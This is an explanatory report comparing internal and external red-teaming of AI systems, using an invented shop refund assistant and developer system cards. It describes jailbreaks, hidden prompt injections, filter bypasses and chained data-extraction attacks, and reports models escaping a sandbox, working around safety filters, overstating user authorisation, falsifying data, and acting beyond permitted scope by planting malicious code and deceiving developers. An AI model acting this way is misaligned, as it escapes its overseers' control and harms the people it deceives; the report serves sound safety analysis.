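# Internal and external red-teaming of AI systems before and after launch

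## What red-teaming is and how its rounds are placed around a launch

Red-teaming an AI system means attacking it with the permission of the people responsible for it, so that they can fix the failures the attack reveals. The attackers, called the red team, might try to get a chatbot to produce forbidden text or an assistant to hand over another customer's records. They work in rounds, each a bounded period of testing by one team on a stated version of the system. Developers often have their own staff run the first round and outsiders run a later one. Some continue testing after the launch, when the system opens to its intended users.

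A US presidential order of October 2023, no longer in force, defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in ...". Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, found that wording too vague to base rules on. The definition doesn't specify which failures the team should look for, who besides the developer should take part, or what must be done with the findings.

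The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with contributions from more than 100 experts, describes the ability to tailor tests to a specific system as a key advantage of red-teaming. It also warns that a round which finds nothing does not show that the risk is low, because testers often miss bugs, especially when they have little access or few resources. The report cites research that raises doubts about whether red-teaming gives reliable and reproducible results, because the outcome varies with the make-up of the team, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tools the model can use.

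### From war games to chatbots

The term "red-teaming" comes from the military. In 1812 the Prussian army adopted a tabletop war game with blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy, as Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) recount in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which the red team played the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency brought the idea to computing in the 1980s, when independent evaluators played the attacker against classified systems. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) recommended red-teaming for AI. The practice spread quickly after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. At the hacker conference DEF CON in 2023, over 2,000 volunteers tried to get the largest language models to produce harmful content, according to Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) in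 *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*.

In computer security, a red team usually tries to break into one specific target. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red Teaming* calls the definition in AI "fuzzier". Majumdar and colleagues think that AI companies miss the point of red-teaming if they test only what they have already built, because red teams once challenged plans before anyone had carried them out. This criticism is partly fair, but a failure that depends on the finished product's tools can only appear once the product exists. The *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2024), from Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI), recommends doing both, with the red team analysing risks from the planning phase onwards and then attacking the whole system before release.

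### A refund assistant, and other ways to test it

As a running example, an invented online shop wants a refund assistant, a chat window where customers can ask for their money back. The shop rents a language model from an AI company and writes instructions for it, including a rule that refunds end 30 days after delivery. It connects tools that look up orders and pay out up to £50 without human approval. It also adds safeguards, which are any measures meant to prevent harmful behaviour, such as a filter for abusive text or a check that the customer has logged in. A build is one fixed combination of model, instructions, tools and safeguards, so changing any of them creates a new build.

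The shop could test the assistant with a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases. It might run the same 500 written refund requests through the assistant and a competitor's product, then count the correct decisions each makes. A red team has no fixed list. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the British online safety regulator, describes red-teaming as a bespoke activity in which testers adjust their attacks as results come in and focus on any weakness they find. This makes it hard to compare one exercise with another.

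A red team also does not measure how common a failure is. Microsoft's *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications* warns against treating a few striking examples as a rate. It recommends a first round of manual red-teaming to learn which harms exist, followed by systematic measurement. Under that approach, the shop would write its 500 test cases after the red team's first visit.

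An audit is a formal review of whether a system or an organisation meets a standard. An auditor might check that the shop logs every refund and has put someone in charge of complaints. According to earlier security work cited by Feffer and colleagues, red-teaming "is not an audit", and people share less about possible weaknesses when they mistake it for one. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay people who report flaws. It needs no appointed team or end date, and the participants decide where to look. Browser makers' records of these reports are one source of evidence on how insiders and outsiders differ.

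### The model and the product around it

Red-teaming refers to two different activities. In one, testers send text to a model through an API and study its responses. In the other, they attack the deployed product, with its instructions, tools, data and users.

The AI company that supplies the model may have spent months testing whether it will produce hate speech or help with weapons, but nobody there knows about the shop's 30-day rule. Suppose a customer writes that a parcel delivered in March came last week, and the assistant issues a refund without looking up the order. A test of the model alone would have missed this failure, because the model's text was polite and harmless and the fault lies in the connection between that text and the payment tool.

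Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) use cases of this kind in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* to argue that secure parts can make an insecure system, because attackers go for the weakest link, whether it is AI or ordinary software. With proper controls, engineers can also build a secure system from insecure parts. For example, the shop could make the payment tool check the delivery date itself, whatever the model's output. Sinha and colleagues also draw on a review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on the older practice of red-teaming in computer security. All of the AI papers described attacks on an AI component, but none reported exploiting the conventional software around it. None of the security papers described an attack on an AI component. The review therefore found no paper covering failures like the refund, which involved both the model and the payment tool.

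Microsoft advises companies to test both layers, before and after adding safeguards, and to attack the application through the interface its customers will use. The reason, according to AISI, is that a system like the shop's is not guaranteed to be secure just because it is built on a well-tested model run by another company.

A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to do something its developer has ruled out. If the shop has limited its assistant to orders and returns, a customer who gets a poem about the sea by asking it to play a clerk who writes verse has used a harmless jailbreak. A prompt injection consists of instructions hidden in material the system reads, such as an email or a web page, that turn the system against its user. For example, a customer might ask the assistant to summarise a supplier's email, unaware that it contains an instruction, in white letters on a white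 background, for any AI reader to answer in rhyme. The hidden instruction could instead be to send the customer's address to a stranger. AISI classes both attacks as prompt injection, calling jailbreaks "direct" and hidden instructions "indirect", but the separate names make it clearer that the user is the attacker in a jailbreak and the victim in a prompt injection.

### Who counts as an outsider

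An internal team is employed by the organisation that builds or deploys the system. An external team comes from outside that organisation. The label depends on which system is being tested, so the AI company's own red team is internal when it tests the model and external when it tests the refund assistant.

Employees usually understand the technology and have secure jobs. Gillespie and colleagues, who work at Microsoft Research, add that employees may be unable to refuse a red-teaming request, and that company norms or non-disclosure agreements may keep them from raising concerns publicly. Even within a company, some red-teamers can be more independent than others, and AISI asks that whoever plans the attacks be independent of the manager responsible for the product.

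"External" covers a much wider range of testers. Paid contractors are the closest to the developer. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study, includes two people at outsourcing firms hired to test systems their clients had built. Invited experts depend on the company less. OpenAI asked more than 50 of them to test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, most with backgrounds in cybersecurity or in trust and safety, the branch of a technology company that deals with abuse. According to Gillespie and colleagues, companies often reward such experts with prestige, free use of the product or job opportunities instead of money.

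Government institutes don't work for a client. The British one, now called the AI Security Institute, independently tests models and the strength of companies' safeguards, though any institute needs the developer to give it access before a launch. Unpaid researchers choose their own targets and may publish what they like. Without the developer's permission, their work falls outside the strict definition of red-teaming, and Ofcom reports that some researchers and civil society groups cannot carry out independent assessments. Public contestants are the most mixed group. The organisers at DEF CON lowered the technical barriers enough for novices and even children to take part alongside security consultants and doctoral students. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, draws on observations of three public events and 26 interviews, and asks whether the public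 in such exercises is being protected or merely used.

Red-teamers who are more independent of the developer tend to know less about the system. An employee can read the assistant's instructions and ask the engineer who wrote them, while a contestant sees only a chat window. Other outsiders get something in between. Bengio and colleagues note that outside teams have limited access but can still surface "distinct insights".

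### The rounds in order

Suppose the shop plans to launch its assistant in November. In September, five employees who did not work on it spend two weeks attacking build 1. They start without a list of harms, as Microsoft recommends, because open-ended search can uncover problems the builders never considered. They draw up the list from what they find and use it to guide later rounds. The team finds that the assistant accepts whatever delivery date a customer claims, and that it will write poems if asked through role-play.

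The engineers move the date check into the payment tool and tighten the instructions to produce build 2. The staff then repeat each successful attack many times, because a language model can give different outputs for the same input. AISI warns that an attack that fails in a test may succeed later in real use. An attack that works one time in twenty has about a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row.

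The external round begins in October, on build 2. The shop hires a security firm and invites two retired returns clerks, who soon notice that a customer can split one £200 order into five claims of £40, each below the limit for automatic payment. Build 3 adds up all the claims on an order. The testers try the split again, along with September's attacks, in case the new fix has broken an old one. The shop then launches build 3.

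In December the shop raises the automatic limit to £100 and the AI company updates the model. Customers are now using a build that no red team has attacked. AISI names changes like these as reasons for another round, including revised instructions, an updated model, altered safeguards and a new kind of threat.

Few developers are publicly known to have followed the whole sequence. Feffer and colleagues examined six exercises from the early years of chatbots and found that some organisations ran a single round, while others used early results to direct later rounds. Some used experts from both inside and outside the company, which can merge the internal and external rounds into one.

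The public record of testing is even thinner for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) searched for public information on 30 prominent agents already on the market. They found no internal safety results for 25 and no information on third-party testing for 23. They could document outside testing only for Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. Only four agents had a system card (a published account of a system's tests and limits) that covered the agent itself. For most of the others, they found only tests of the underlying model or nothing. Yet 18 of the 30 had a bug bounty or another channel for reporting flaws, which suggests that some companies rely on outsiders more after launch than before it.

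A company may red-team a system and publish little or nothing about it. HubSpot, which sells business software, had a security firm attack its Breeze agents but published neither the method nor the results. It is even harder for outsiders to tell whether a company retested a system after a fix. Majumdar and colleagues consider this retesting essential, and write that red-teaming becomes a performance without a process for making fixes and checking that they cause no new problems.

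### What a second round and a better attack might add

A second round costs money and can delay a launch, but it seems to have wide support. Feffer and colleagues cite a survey in which 98% of respondents agreed that leading AI laboratories should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models. That agreement doesn't show whether a different team finds different failures.

A useful measure is the overlap, meaning the failures that two teams both find when they search independently. If the shop's staff found 20 failures and the contractors 15, an overlap of 12 would mean that the contractors added three. An overlap of two would mean that they added 13, and would also suggest that many more remain. The usual sequence makes this overlap impossible to measure, because the contractors attack build 2, in which the engineers have already fixed much of what the staff found. The contractors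 can't find those failures again, even if they think exactly as the staff do. Their new findings may come from a different perspective, but they may also be failures introduced in build 2 or the result of extra hours of searching.

The other open question is which attacks reveal the most about the shop's assistant. The attack that takes the least effort is a known attack string, which the tester copies unchanged from text already published or used against other systems. In an adaptive attack, the tester responds to the target's behavior, for example by trying new wording when a filter blocks the old. A deployment-specific attack uses the tools, data, rules or users of one particular system, as the split order did. A subtle attack looks like ordinary use and asks for something close to the system's normal task, as when a polite customer misremembers a delivery date. An attack can fit more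 than one category, and the split order is both deployment-specific and subtle.

Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal. If six of 200 attempts end in an improper refund, the rate is 3%. But the rate for the same build might be 0% against a well-known jailbreak prompt and 40% against split orders, so the figure means little unless the reader knows which attack produced it.

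## What developers report about their internal and external rounds

Most of what the public knows about internal and external rounds comes from the companies that run them. They publish guides to their methods and, at launch, often a system card with some of the test results. These documents include findings with dates and numbers, but each company is describing tests of its own product, and it usually changes several things between one team's round and the next.

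### How OpenAI sets up an external round

OpenAI has brought in outside testers for its main launches since the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company did this up to November 2024. OpenAI's own staff first list the harms they consider likely, based on early test results, past problems and expected uses, and write questions for each area. For bias, they might ask whether the model treats job applicants differently by race or religion when an employer uses it for hiring.

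According to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), staff make the first list of areas to test because they already know the model, and outsiders later refine or widen it. The list gives the outsiders a head start but also passes on the insiders' assumptions. If the online shop told its two returns clerks to look for rude answers, they might never try splitting an order. OpenAI can reduce this problem by leaving the instructions open, which it often does when it wants to discover new risks. When it wants structured results, it may decide in advance which areas to test and which attackers to imitate.

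OpenAI chooses whom to invite based on the areas it wants tested. For GPT-4 it prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the risk of a model seeking power. For DALL-E 3 it focused more on misleading images and bias. It also considers testers' education, age, gender, location and languages. OpenAI may keep some testing internal because intellectual property or legal problems make outside testing impractical, in which case outside testers can't find failures in those areas.

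Testers can send thousands of prompts by program through an API, or use the product's own chat window to stay closer to ordinary use. A special feedback platform can also show them several answers side by side and ask set questions about each. Ahmad and colleagues point out that a chat window encourages exploration, while a data-labelling screen steers people towards specific tasks. The choice of interface could therefore lead two teams with equally good ideas to different findings.

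Each tester records the prompt and the output, or the whole conversation, along with a category, a risk rating and often the reasons for the rating. OpenAI's staff, rather than the tester, then decide whether each example breaks an existing policy. If no policy covers it, they have to write one or change what they want the model to do.

The last step turns findings into tests that staff can repeat on later models. Open-ended testing of DALL-E 3 exposed gaps around misleading images, self-harm and sexually explicit content. OpenAI then had GPT-4 write many more prompts like the testers' own. A classifier built on GPT-4 checked whether the language model that passes requests to DALL-E 3 had refused forbidden requests or rewritten them safely. This is a sensible way to get more from an expensive round of testing, but an internal test of the next model may then rest on an outsider's idea, which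 makes it harder to count what insiders and outsiders each find.

### Four versions a developer can hand over

The white paper also compares four versions of a system that a developer could give red-teamers. "Post-training" here means the later training that teaches a raw model to follow instructions and refuse some requests.

| Version under attack | What the developer gains | What the developer loses |
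|---|---|---|
| Before launch, without safeguards | An early view of the model's abilities, in time to influence post-training | The model is harder to use and shows less of what it can do; the results don't describe the finished product; staff may have to prepare a special version |
| Before launch, with some safeguards | A test of refusals and of abilities added in post-training, in time to design the protections around the model | The results still don't describe the finished product |
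| Before launch, with safeguards on both model and system | A test of some of the filters and other protections around the model | The version may lack the policy enforcement and the detection of abuse that the live product has |
| After launch, as users meet it | A test of the whole product, including connected tools, monitoring and enforcement | Users already have the product when the findings arrive |

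The shop's split order shows how much this choice matters. A tester with only the bare model and no payment tool could not have found the failure. The clerks found it on build 2 because that build could pay out money. Tests on build 2 might still be misleading, though. If the shop's staff start reviewing unusual refunds only after the launch, a customer who splits forty orders in a week would get away with it in October, before those reviews begin, but would lose the account for doing the same in December.

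A developer that wants both early warning and a realistic test needs more than one round of red-teaming. OpenAI notes that its red-teamers may test several versions of a model during a campaign. A company that reports only that "external experts tested the model" leaves out which version they tested, which is the fact a reader most needs to interpret the result.

### Two finds from 2022 and 2024

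Ahmad and colleagues describe two problems that red-teamers found in models OpenAI has since replaced. In 2022, testers of DALL-E 2 discovered that "visual synonyms" could get past the defences against sexually explicit images. A visual synonym is an innocent word for something that looks like the forbidden thing, such as "ketchup" for blood. OpenAI strengthened the defences before it deployed the system. In 2024, testers who talked to GPT-4o found that it sometimes imitated their voices without being asked. OpenAI built safeguards and tests to detect any departure from the preset voices.

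The two discoveries support different arguments for a second team. Someone had to invent the visual synonyms by thinking about how the filter worked and what it would miss. The voice imitation was unintended model behavior, so almost anyone might have found it after enough hours of conversation. Ahmad and colleagues present both as benefits of external red-teaming, but they do not report whether OpenAI's staff had looked for either failure and missed it. The cases therefore show that red-teaming found serious problems, but not that it took an outsider to find them.

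### Microsoft's hundred products and its search for outsiders

Microsoft's red-teaming record comes mainly from insiders. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 operations between 2021 and October 2024. The company's AI Red Team, founded in 2018, finds the risks and leaves the fixes to product teams. The team is internal but has some distance from the people whose work it attacks.

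The team starts from a possible real-world harm and works backwards to the attacks that might cause it. In one operation, testers used prompts in a language with little training data to learn which internal functions an application had. They then hid instructions in material the application read, to make it write a script using those functions. Running the script let them extract private user data, which they could not have done with any single step.

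Another operation targeted a service that used AI to process videos. The service ran outdated conventional video software, which let an attacker upload a malicious file and potentially reach internal resources. Sinha and colleagues found no AI red-teaming paper that reported exploiting the conventional software around a model, so this case is an exception. It suggests that red teams test such software more often than the research literature shows, at least at a company with a long history in computer security.

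Bullwinkel and colleagues report that in several operations they needed outside specialists to assess the risk of an output, because neither their own team nor a language model could do it reliably. They name medicine, cybersecurity and weapons as fields where only experts can evaluate the content. Such specialists can help even if they find no new attacks, by telling the team whether an output it already has is dangerous.

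The team also tested its Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. The models' safety training was only in English, but refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over "surprisingly well" to the other three languages. Bullwinkel and colleagues leave open whether this holds for languages with less training data.

On July 27, 2026, Microsoft announced its External Red Team Alliance, or EXTRA. In *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, the company argues that many of the most serious failures require expert, linguistic or regional knowledge that "no single internal team can fully replicate". One part of the alliance funds 18 university labs on six continents. The other is a network of specialists, such as people who know a particular language or type of attack, who can take part directly in red-teaming.

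Only the network resembles an external round. Microsoft gives the universities unrestricted gifts and doesn't ask for predefined results. *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative* (Pistorius, 2026) puts the gift to the University of Washington at $25,000, and NYU (2026) reports the same sum for its Alignment Research Group. If all 18 labs received that much, the total would be $450,000. The lack of conditions protects the labs' independence, but it also lets a lab belong to the "red team alliance" without attacking a Microsoft product.

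Microsoft's argument for using outside testers is plausible, and it carries some weight because the company has one of the most experienced internal teams. But the announcement doesn't list any failures that outsiders found and the internal team missed. The Phi-3.5 result is slight evidence against the argument, since an internal team tested four languages and found less variation than it expected. The case for regional experts is probably strongest for the languages and cultures that test didn't cover.

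### Google leaves the method to outside groups

Google has asked outside groups that test its Gemini models to design their own methods within a subject area. This makes the groups less likely to adopt the assumptions of Google's own staff. A group that knows about chemical hazards, for example, can decide for itself what counts as a worrying conversation. But the results are hard to compare. If one group spends a week on long conversations and another runs an automated test overnight, their findings reflect different methods as well as different expertise.

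In its general statements, Google says that it uses both internal and external teams but gives little detail about either. Its *AI Responsibility Update* (2025) describes internal and external teams that look for weaknesses, and the 2026 update adds that testing covers both models and products. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework*, which covers the most severe risks, Google involves external parties "where required or appropriate", wording that leaves it considerable discretion.

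After Google launched Gemini 3, a model it has since replaced, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz complained that the company had not named the outside institutions that tested it. Mowshowitz argued that named testers could at least confirm the basic facts at release, even if their full reports took longer. Readers who know who the testers were can also ask them how long they had and what they were allowed to try.

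### Insiders and outsiders on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on September 3, 2026, covers tests of one model by both OpenAI's staff and several outside groups, which allows a closer comparison. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

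OpenAI's internal team attacked Astra together with its safeguards. The team replayed old jailbreaks, tried systematic variations of them and searched for new methods. For much of this work, the team could read Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before it answers, and the private policies its safeguards follow. The old cyber jailbreaks and their variations produced no qualifying attacks on ExploitBench, a benchmark that tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working exploits. The search for new methods found jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them.

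Four private red-teaming firms also attacked Astra, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. To qualify, a jailbreak had to unlock behaviour that OpenAI's policies forbid. OpenAI then measured how much the jailbreak weakened the model's abilities, so one that produced forbidden but useless advice might not qualify.

At face value, the internal team did better than the external firms, the opposite of what one would expect from the usual case for external testing. Differences in access explain at least part of the gap. The firms had a testing API that showed them which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attack, which is more than a customer sees. But OpenAI describes only its internal team as reading the chain of thought and the safeguard policies, which it acknowledges makes jailbreaks easier to discover. The internal team also had a great deal of computing power. OpenAI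 estimates that for one part of its automated attacks, just running the model under attack used the equivalent of 200,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip, or almost 23 years on a single chip.

The card gives no figure for how long the four firms worked and doesn't state whether they tested Astra before or after OpenAI fixed the jailbreaks its own team found. If they tested it afterwards, they may have found nothing because the fixes worked. The firms had also worked with OpenAI over several launches, which let them learn its policies and refine their attacks. That experience should make them better testers, though it may also make their habits more like those of the internal team.

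Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, when the tests concerned whether a model stays within its assigned task. OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking exercises and planted an easier target in the surrounding test system, which a well-behaved model should leave alone. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of cases at the highest reasoning setting, while Astra never did.

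The UK AI Security Institute built a different test, based on recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source software projects. It put Astra in a simulated hacking exercise where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra acted outside the exercise's permitted scope in 60 of 499 runs (12%). In some runs it contributed malicious code to a simulated project and invented identities to deceive the developers. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra went outside the permitted scope in two of 500 runs.

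This is the best evidence in the card that a second team can add something important. The institute tested for something that OpenAI's planted-target test did not cover, and the result was much more worrying. However, OpenAI's own staff could have designed the scenario from the same incidents. It is also unclear what the 12% means, because Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and the institute does not yet know how much this influenced its actions.

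Safety results can vary with the choice of test. On OpenAI's own biology tests, Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the most severe requests and 97.0% of those with both peaceful and harmful uses. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that Astra refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse. This figure was lower even though SecureBio tested a version with safeguards on, while OpenAI's figures cover only the model's own answers. The two organisations used different requests, and they probably disagree about which ones the model should refuse.

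OpenAI's automated prompt injection attacks, which hid instructions in outside material, failed 99.79% of the time. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, used 1,810 selected attacks and estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed. Part of the gap arises because OpenAI's figure is for single attempts and Gray Swan's is for 15. If attempts were independent, a 0.21% success rate per attempt would grow to about 3% over 15 attempts. The rest of the gap could come from harder attacks, different tasks or a lack of independence between repeated attempts on the same weak spot.

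Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, had access to a near-final version of Astra for three days and to its chain of thought for two of them. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra wrote in about half of the samples that it might be in a test. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

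### Anthropic's in-house tests and its partners

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, two days before the Astra card. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is for vetted users. A request that needs a jailbreak on Fable may therefore not need one on Mythos.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company ran most of the evaluations in-house. Outside evaluators received versions of the model with and without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, and their findings contributed to the decision to launch. Unless otherwise noted, the card's results come from the final versions, so readers can't assume that outside evaluators and Anthropic's staff tested the same build.

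Anthropic and an external testing partner both saw Mythos 5.1 get around restrictions. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use and found that the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. The partner saw the model exploit a flaw in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated the sandbox incident low in severity.

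These findings are closely related, but Anthropic's staff were using the model for their work, while the partner was testing it. An outside round may bring a new technical environment as well as new people, and a flawed sandbox gives the model an opportunity it might not have had elsewhere. The partner deserves credit for noticing, but the incident provides little evidence about whether Anthropic's staff would have noticed the same thing in the same sandbox.

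Outside testers can also agree with the developer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested whether Mythos 5.1 could speed up AI research, and its findings were consistent with Anthropic's view that this risk remained low. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the newer Mythos 5.2 on November 9, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that that model's system card also includes a METR report. Such agreement doesn't identify new failures, but it can still be useful if METR was free to disagree.

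### What the rules ask for

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) sets the clearest expectation of outside testing. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree that qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, will test any model that could pose large-scale risks. They can skip the outside testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search early and still find no qualified evaluator. The code does not require the outside evaluators to test the same build as the company's staff.

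California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to disclose how far third-party evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, but it doesn't require them to hire any. Anthropic lists this law and the EU code among the rules its compliance framework covers.

In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the federal government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. Thirty days would be ten times as long as Apollo had with Astra. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework works like one. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses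 to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), so the public can't tell whether or how the early access is used for testing.

Governments are also working on red-teaming methods. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) describes a partnership to develop shared datasets and more reproducible ways of attacking AI systems. Shared methods would make different teams' results easier to compare, but if every team used them, the teams might start to miss the same things.

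### Why the records can't separate the team from the test

An external team usually attacks a repaired build, as the shop's contractors did in October, and may also have a different interface and different instructions from the internal team. Because these possible causes change together, the data can't show which one made the difference, a problem statisticians call confounding.

In developers' records, internal and external rounds often differ in more than who did the testing. The *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports that xAI gave outside evaluators an early version of the model, while xAI's own tests included a stored set of jailbreak templates. If the two groups found different failures, the version and the method could explain the difference as well as the people could. The Astra card shows that such differences can favour either group. Insiders with privileged access found jailbreaks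 where four outside firms found none that qualified, and a government institute with a new scenario found misbehaviour where OpenAI's test had found none.

Even experts can overlook a difference between builds. When OpenAI tested Astra's hacking ability, the model broke into a web browser after 29 hours. The experts discovered only afterwards that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the release version. The target was a browser, not an AI system, but the same mistake could easily affect a comparison between two red teams.

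A fair comparison would give the internal and external teams the same frozen build, access, instructions and time. Neither team would see the other's results, and the same judges would score both. The experiment would also need a second internal team. If that team found as many new failures as the external one, the benefit would come from having any second team, and the company could get it without paying contractors. Neither OpenAI's white paper nor its Astra card reports such an experiment. Companies have an understandable reason to avoid one, because they would have to leave known failures unfixed while the second team worked.

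The public also sees only what developers decide to release. By April 2025, Google had made Gemini 2.5 Pro available without a model card, despite earlier promises of openness. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that more documentation was coming (*Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card in apparent violation*, 2025). When the card appeared, the AI governance expert Kevin Bankston criticised it for lacking details such as red-teaming results. He raised two possibilities, which outsiders could not tell apart: Google had not finished its testing, or it had finished and chosen to wait before publishing (Fortune, *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published*).

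Some secrecy is justified. Ahmad and colleagues warn that publishing a little-known jailbreak can help people misuse the model, and OpenAI bases its public account of Astra's safeguards on a longer internal report that it withholds partly for this reason. But readers can't tell whether a detail was withheld because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing. They also can't conclude much from the number of published failures, because OpenAI could present the visual synonyms of 2022 as proof that its red-teaming worked and the absence of qualifying jailbreaks in 2026 as proof that its safeguards did.

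Developers also help decide what counts as a failure. Anthropic reported both internal and external red-teaming of the cyber safeguards on Claude Fable 5. Shortly after the launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model with a prompt. Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Whether the earlier rounds missed something depends on whose definition of a jailbreak is used.

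## Why a second team finds what the first missed: a model of search

The comparison that developers avoid can be modeled on paper with two teams testing one frozen build. The model consists of a list of flaws (weaknesses that can make the system fail) and, for each flaw, the chance that a given team finds it in a week of testing. This leaves out a great deal, but it shows what must be true for outsiders to find more than the staff would have found in the same extra time.

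### Twenty flaws and ten more weeks

If a team has the same chance p of finding a flaw each week, independent of earlier weeks, the flaw survives n weeks with probability (1 − p)^n. A flaw with p = 0.3 has a 70% chance of surviving one week, a 49% chance of surviving two, and about a 3% chance (0.7^10) of surviving ten. A flaw with p = 0.02 has about an 82% chance (0.98^10) of surviving ten weeks.

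Suppose the shop's refund assistant has 20 flaws. Each week, the staff have a 30% chance of finding each of the ten easy flaws (p = 0.3) and a 2% chance of finding each of the ten hard ones (p = 0.02). In ten weeks they can expect to find 9.7 of the easy flaws and 1.8 of the hard ones, about 11.5 in all. On average, they find 3.2 flaws in the first week and only 0.3 in the tenth. The rate falls even though the staff are just as careful, because most of the remaining flaws are ones they are bad at finding.

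The shop can now pay for ten more weeks, and the number of new flaws depends on who does the testing.

| Who tests in weeks 11 to 20 | Weekly chance on the staff's easy flaws | Weekly chance on the staff's hard flaws | New flaws found | Flaws still unfound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same staff | 30% | 2% | 1.8 | 6.7 |
| Outsiders with the staff's chances reversed | 2% | 30% | 8.0 | 0.5 |
| Outsiders with the same chances as the staff | 30% | 2% | 1.8 | 6.7 |
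| Outsiders slightly better on the hard flaws | 30% | 5% | 3.6 | 4.9 |
| Outsiders who are poor at both | 2% | 2% | 1.5 | 6.9 |

The outsiders with reversed chances are no better at testing than the staff. Starting from scratch, either team would find 11.5 flaws in ten weeks. The outsiders' whole advantage comes from being good at finding different flaws. If they shared the staff's probabilities, the shop would be paying a contractor to find the same 1.8 flaws that its own staff would have found.

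A second team's value depends on how good it is at finding the flaws the first team missed. Outsiders' strengths don't have to be the opposite of the staff's, since raising the chance of finding each hard flaw from 2% to 5% a week is enough to double the yield. But outsiders who are different and poor at finding every kind of flaw add slightly less than the tired staff would.

Real testers get better with practice, some flaws matter far more than others, and nobody knows the true probabilities. The argument still holds as long as some flaws remain much harder for the first team to find than others.

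### What could make the probabilities differ

The most obvious difference between insiders and outsiders is that insiders know the intended design. The engineer who wrote the 30-day rule will test it, but because they also know how customers are supposed to claim a refund, they may never try anything else. Inside knowledge can therefore raise p for some flaws and lower it for others. It may be part of why OpenAI's own team outdid the four outside firms on GPT-6 Astra.

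Shared assumptions do more damage because nobody on the team notices them. If everyone at the shop thinks of one order as one claim, p for the split order is close to zero no matter how many weeks they spend searching. Outsiders can pick up the same assumption from a briefing.

A tester's professional field and language also affect which flaws they find. The returns clerks had spent years watching customers split orders. A team that writes only in English will miss a flaw that appears only when customers write in Welsh. Majumdar and colleagues similarly argue that AI vulnerabilities often show up differently across demographic groups and contexts of use.

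Two teams that use the same attack software will tend to find the same things, and using different AI models to generate the attacks might not help much. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) cites earlier findings that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than their individual error rates would predict. In the paper's own study of 38 models, pairs that produced text in more dissimilar ways shared somewhat fewer wrong answers, even after controlling for differences in meaning and ability. The models were answering benchmark questions, not generating attacks, so it is a guess that they also share blind spots as red-teamers, but I would not expect switching providers alone to remove those blind spots.

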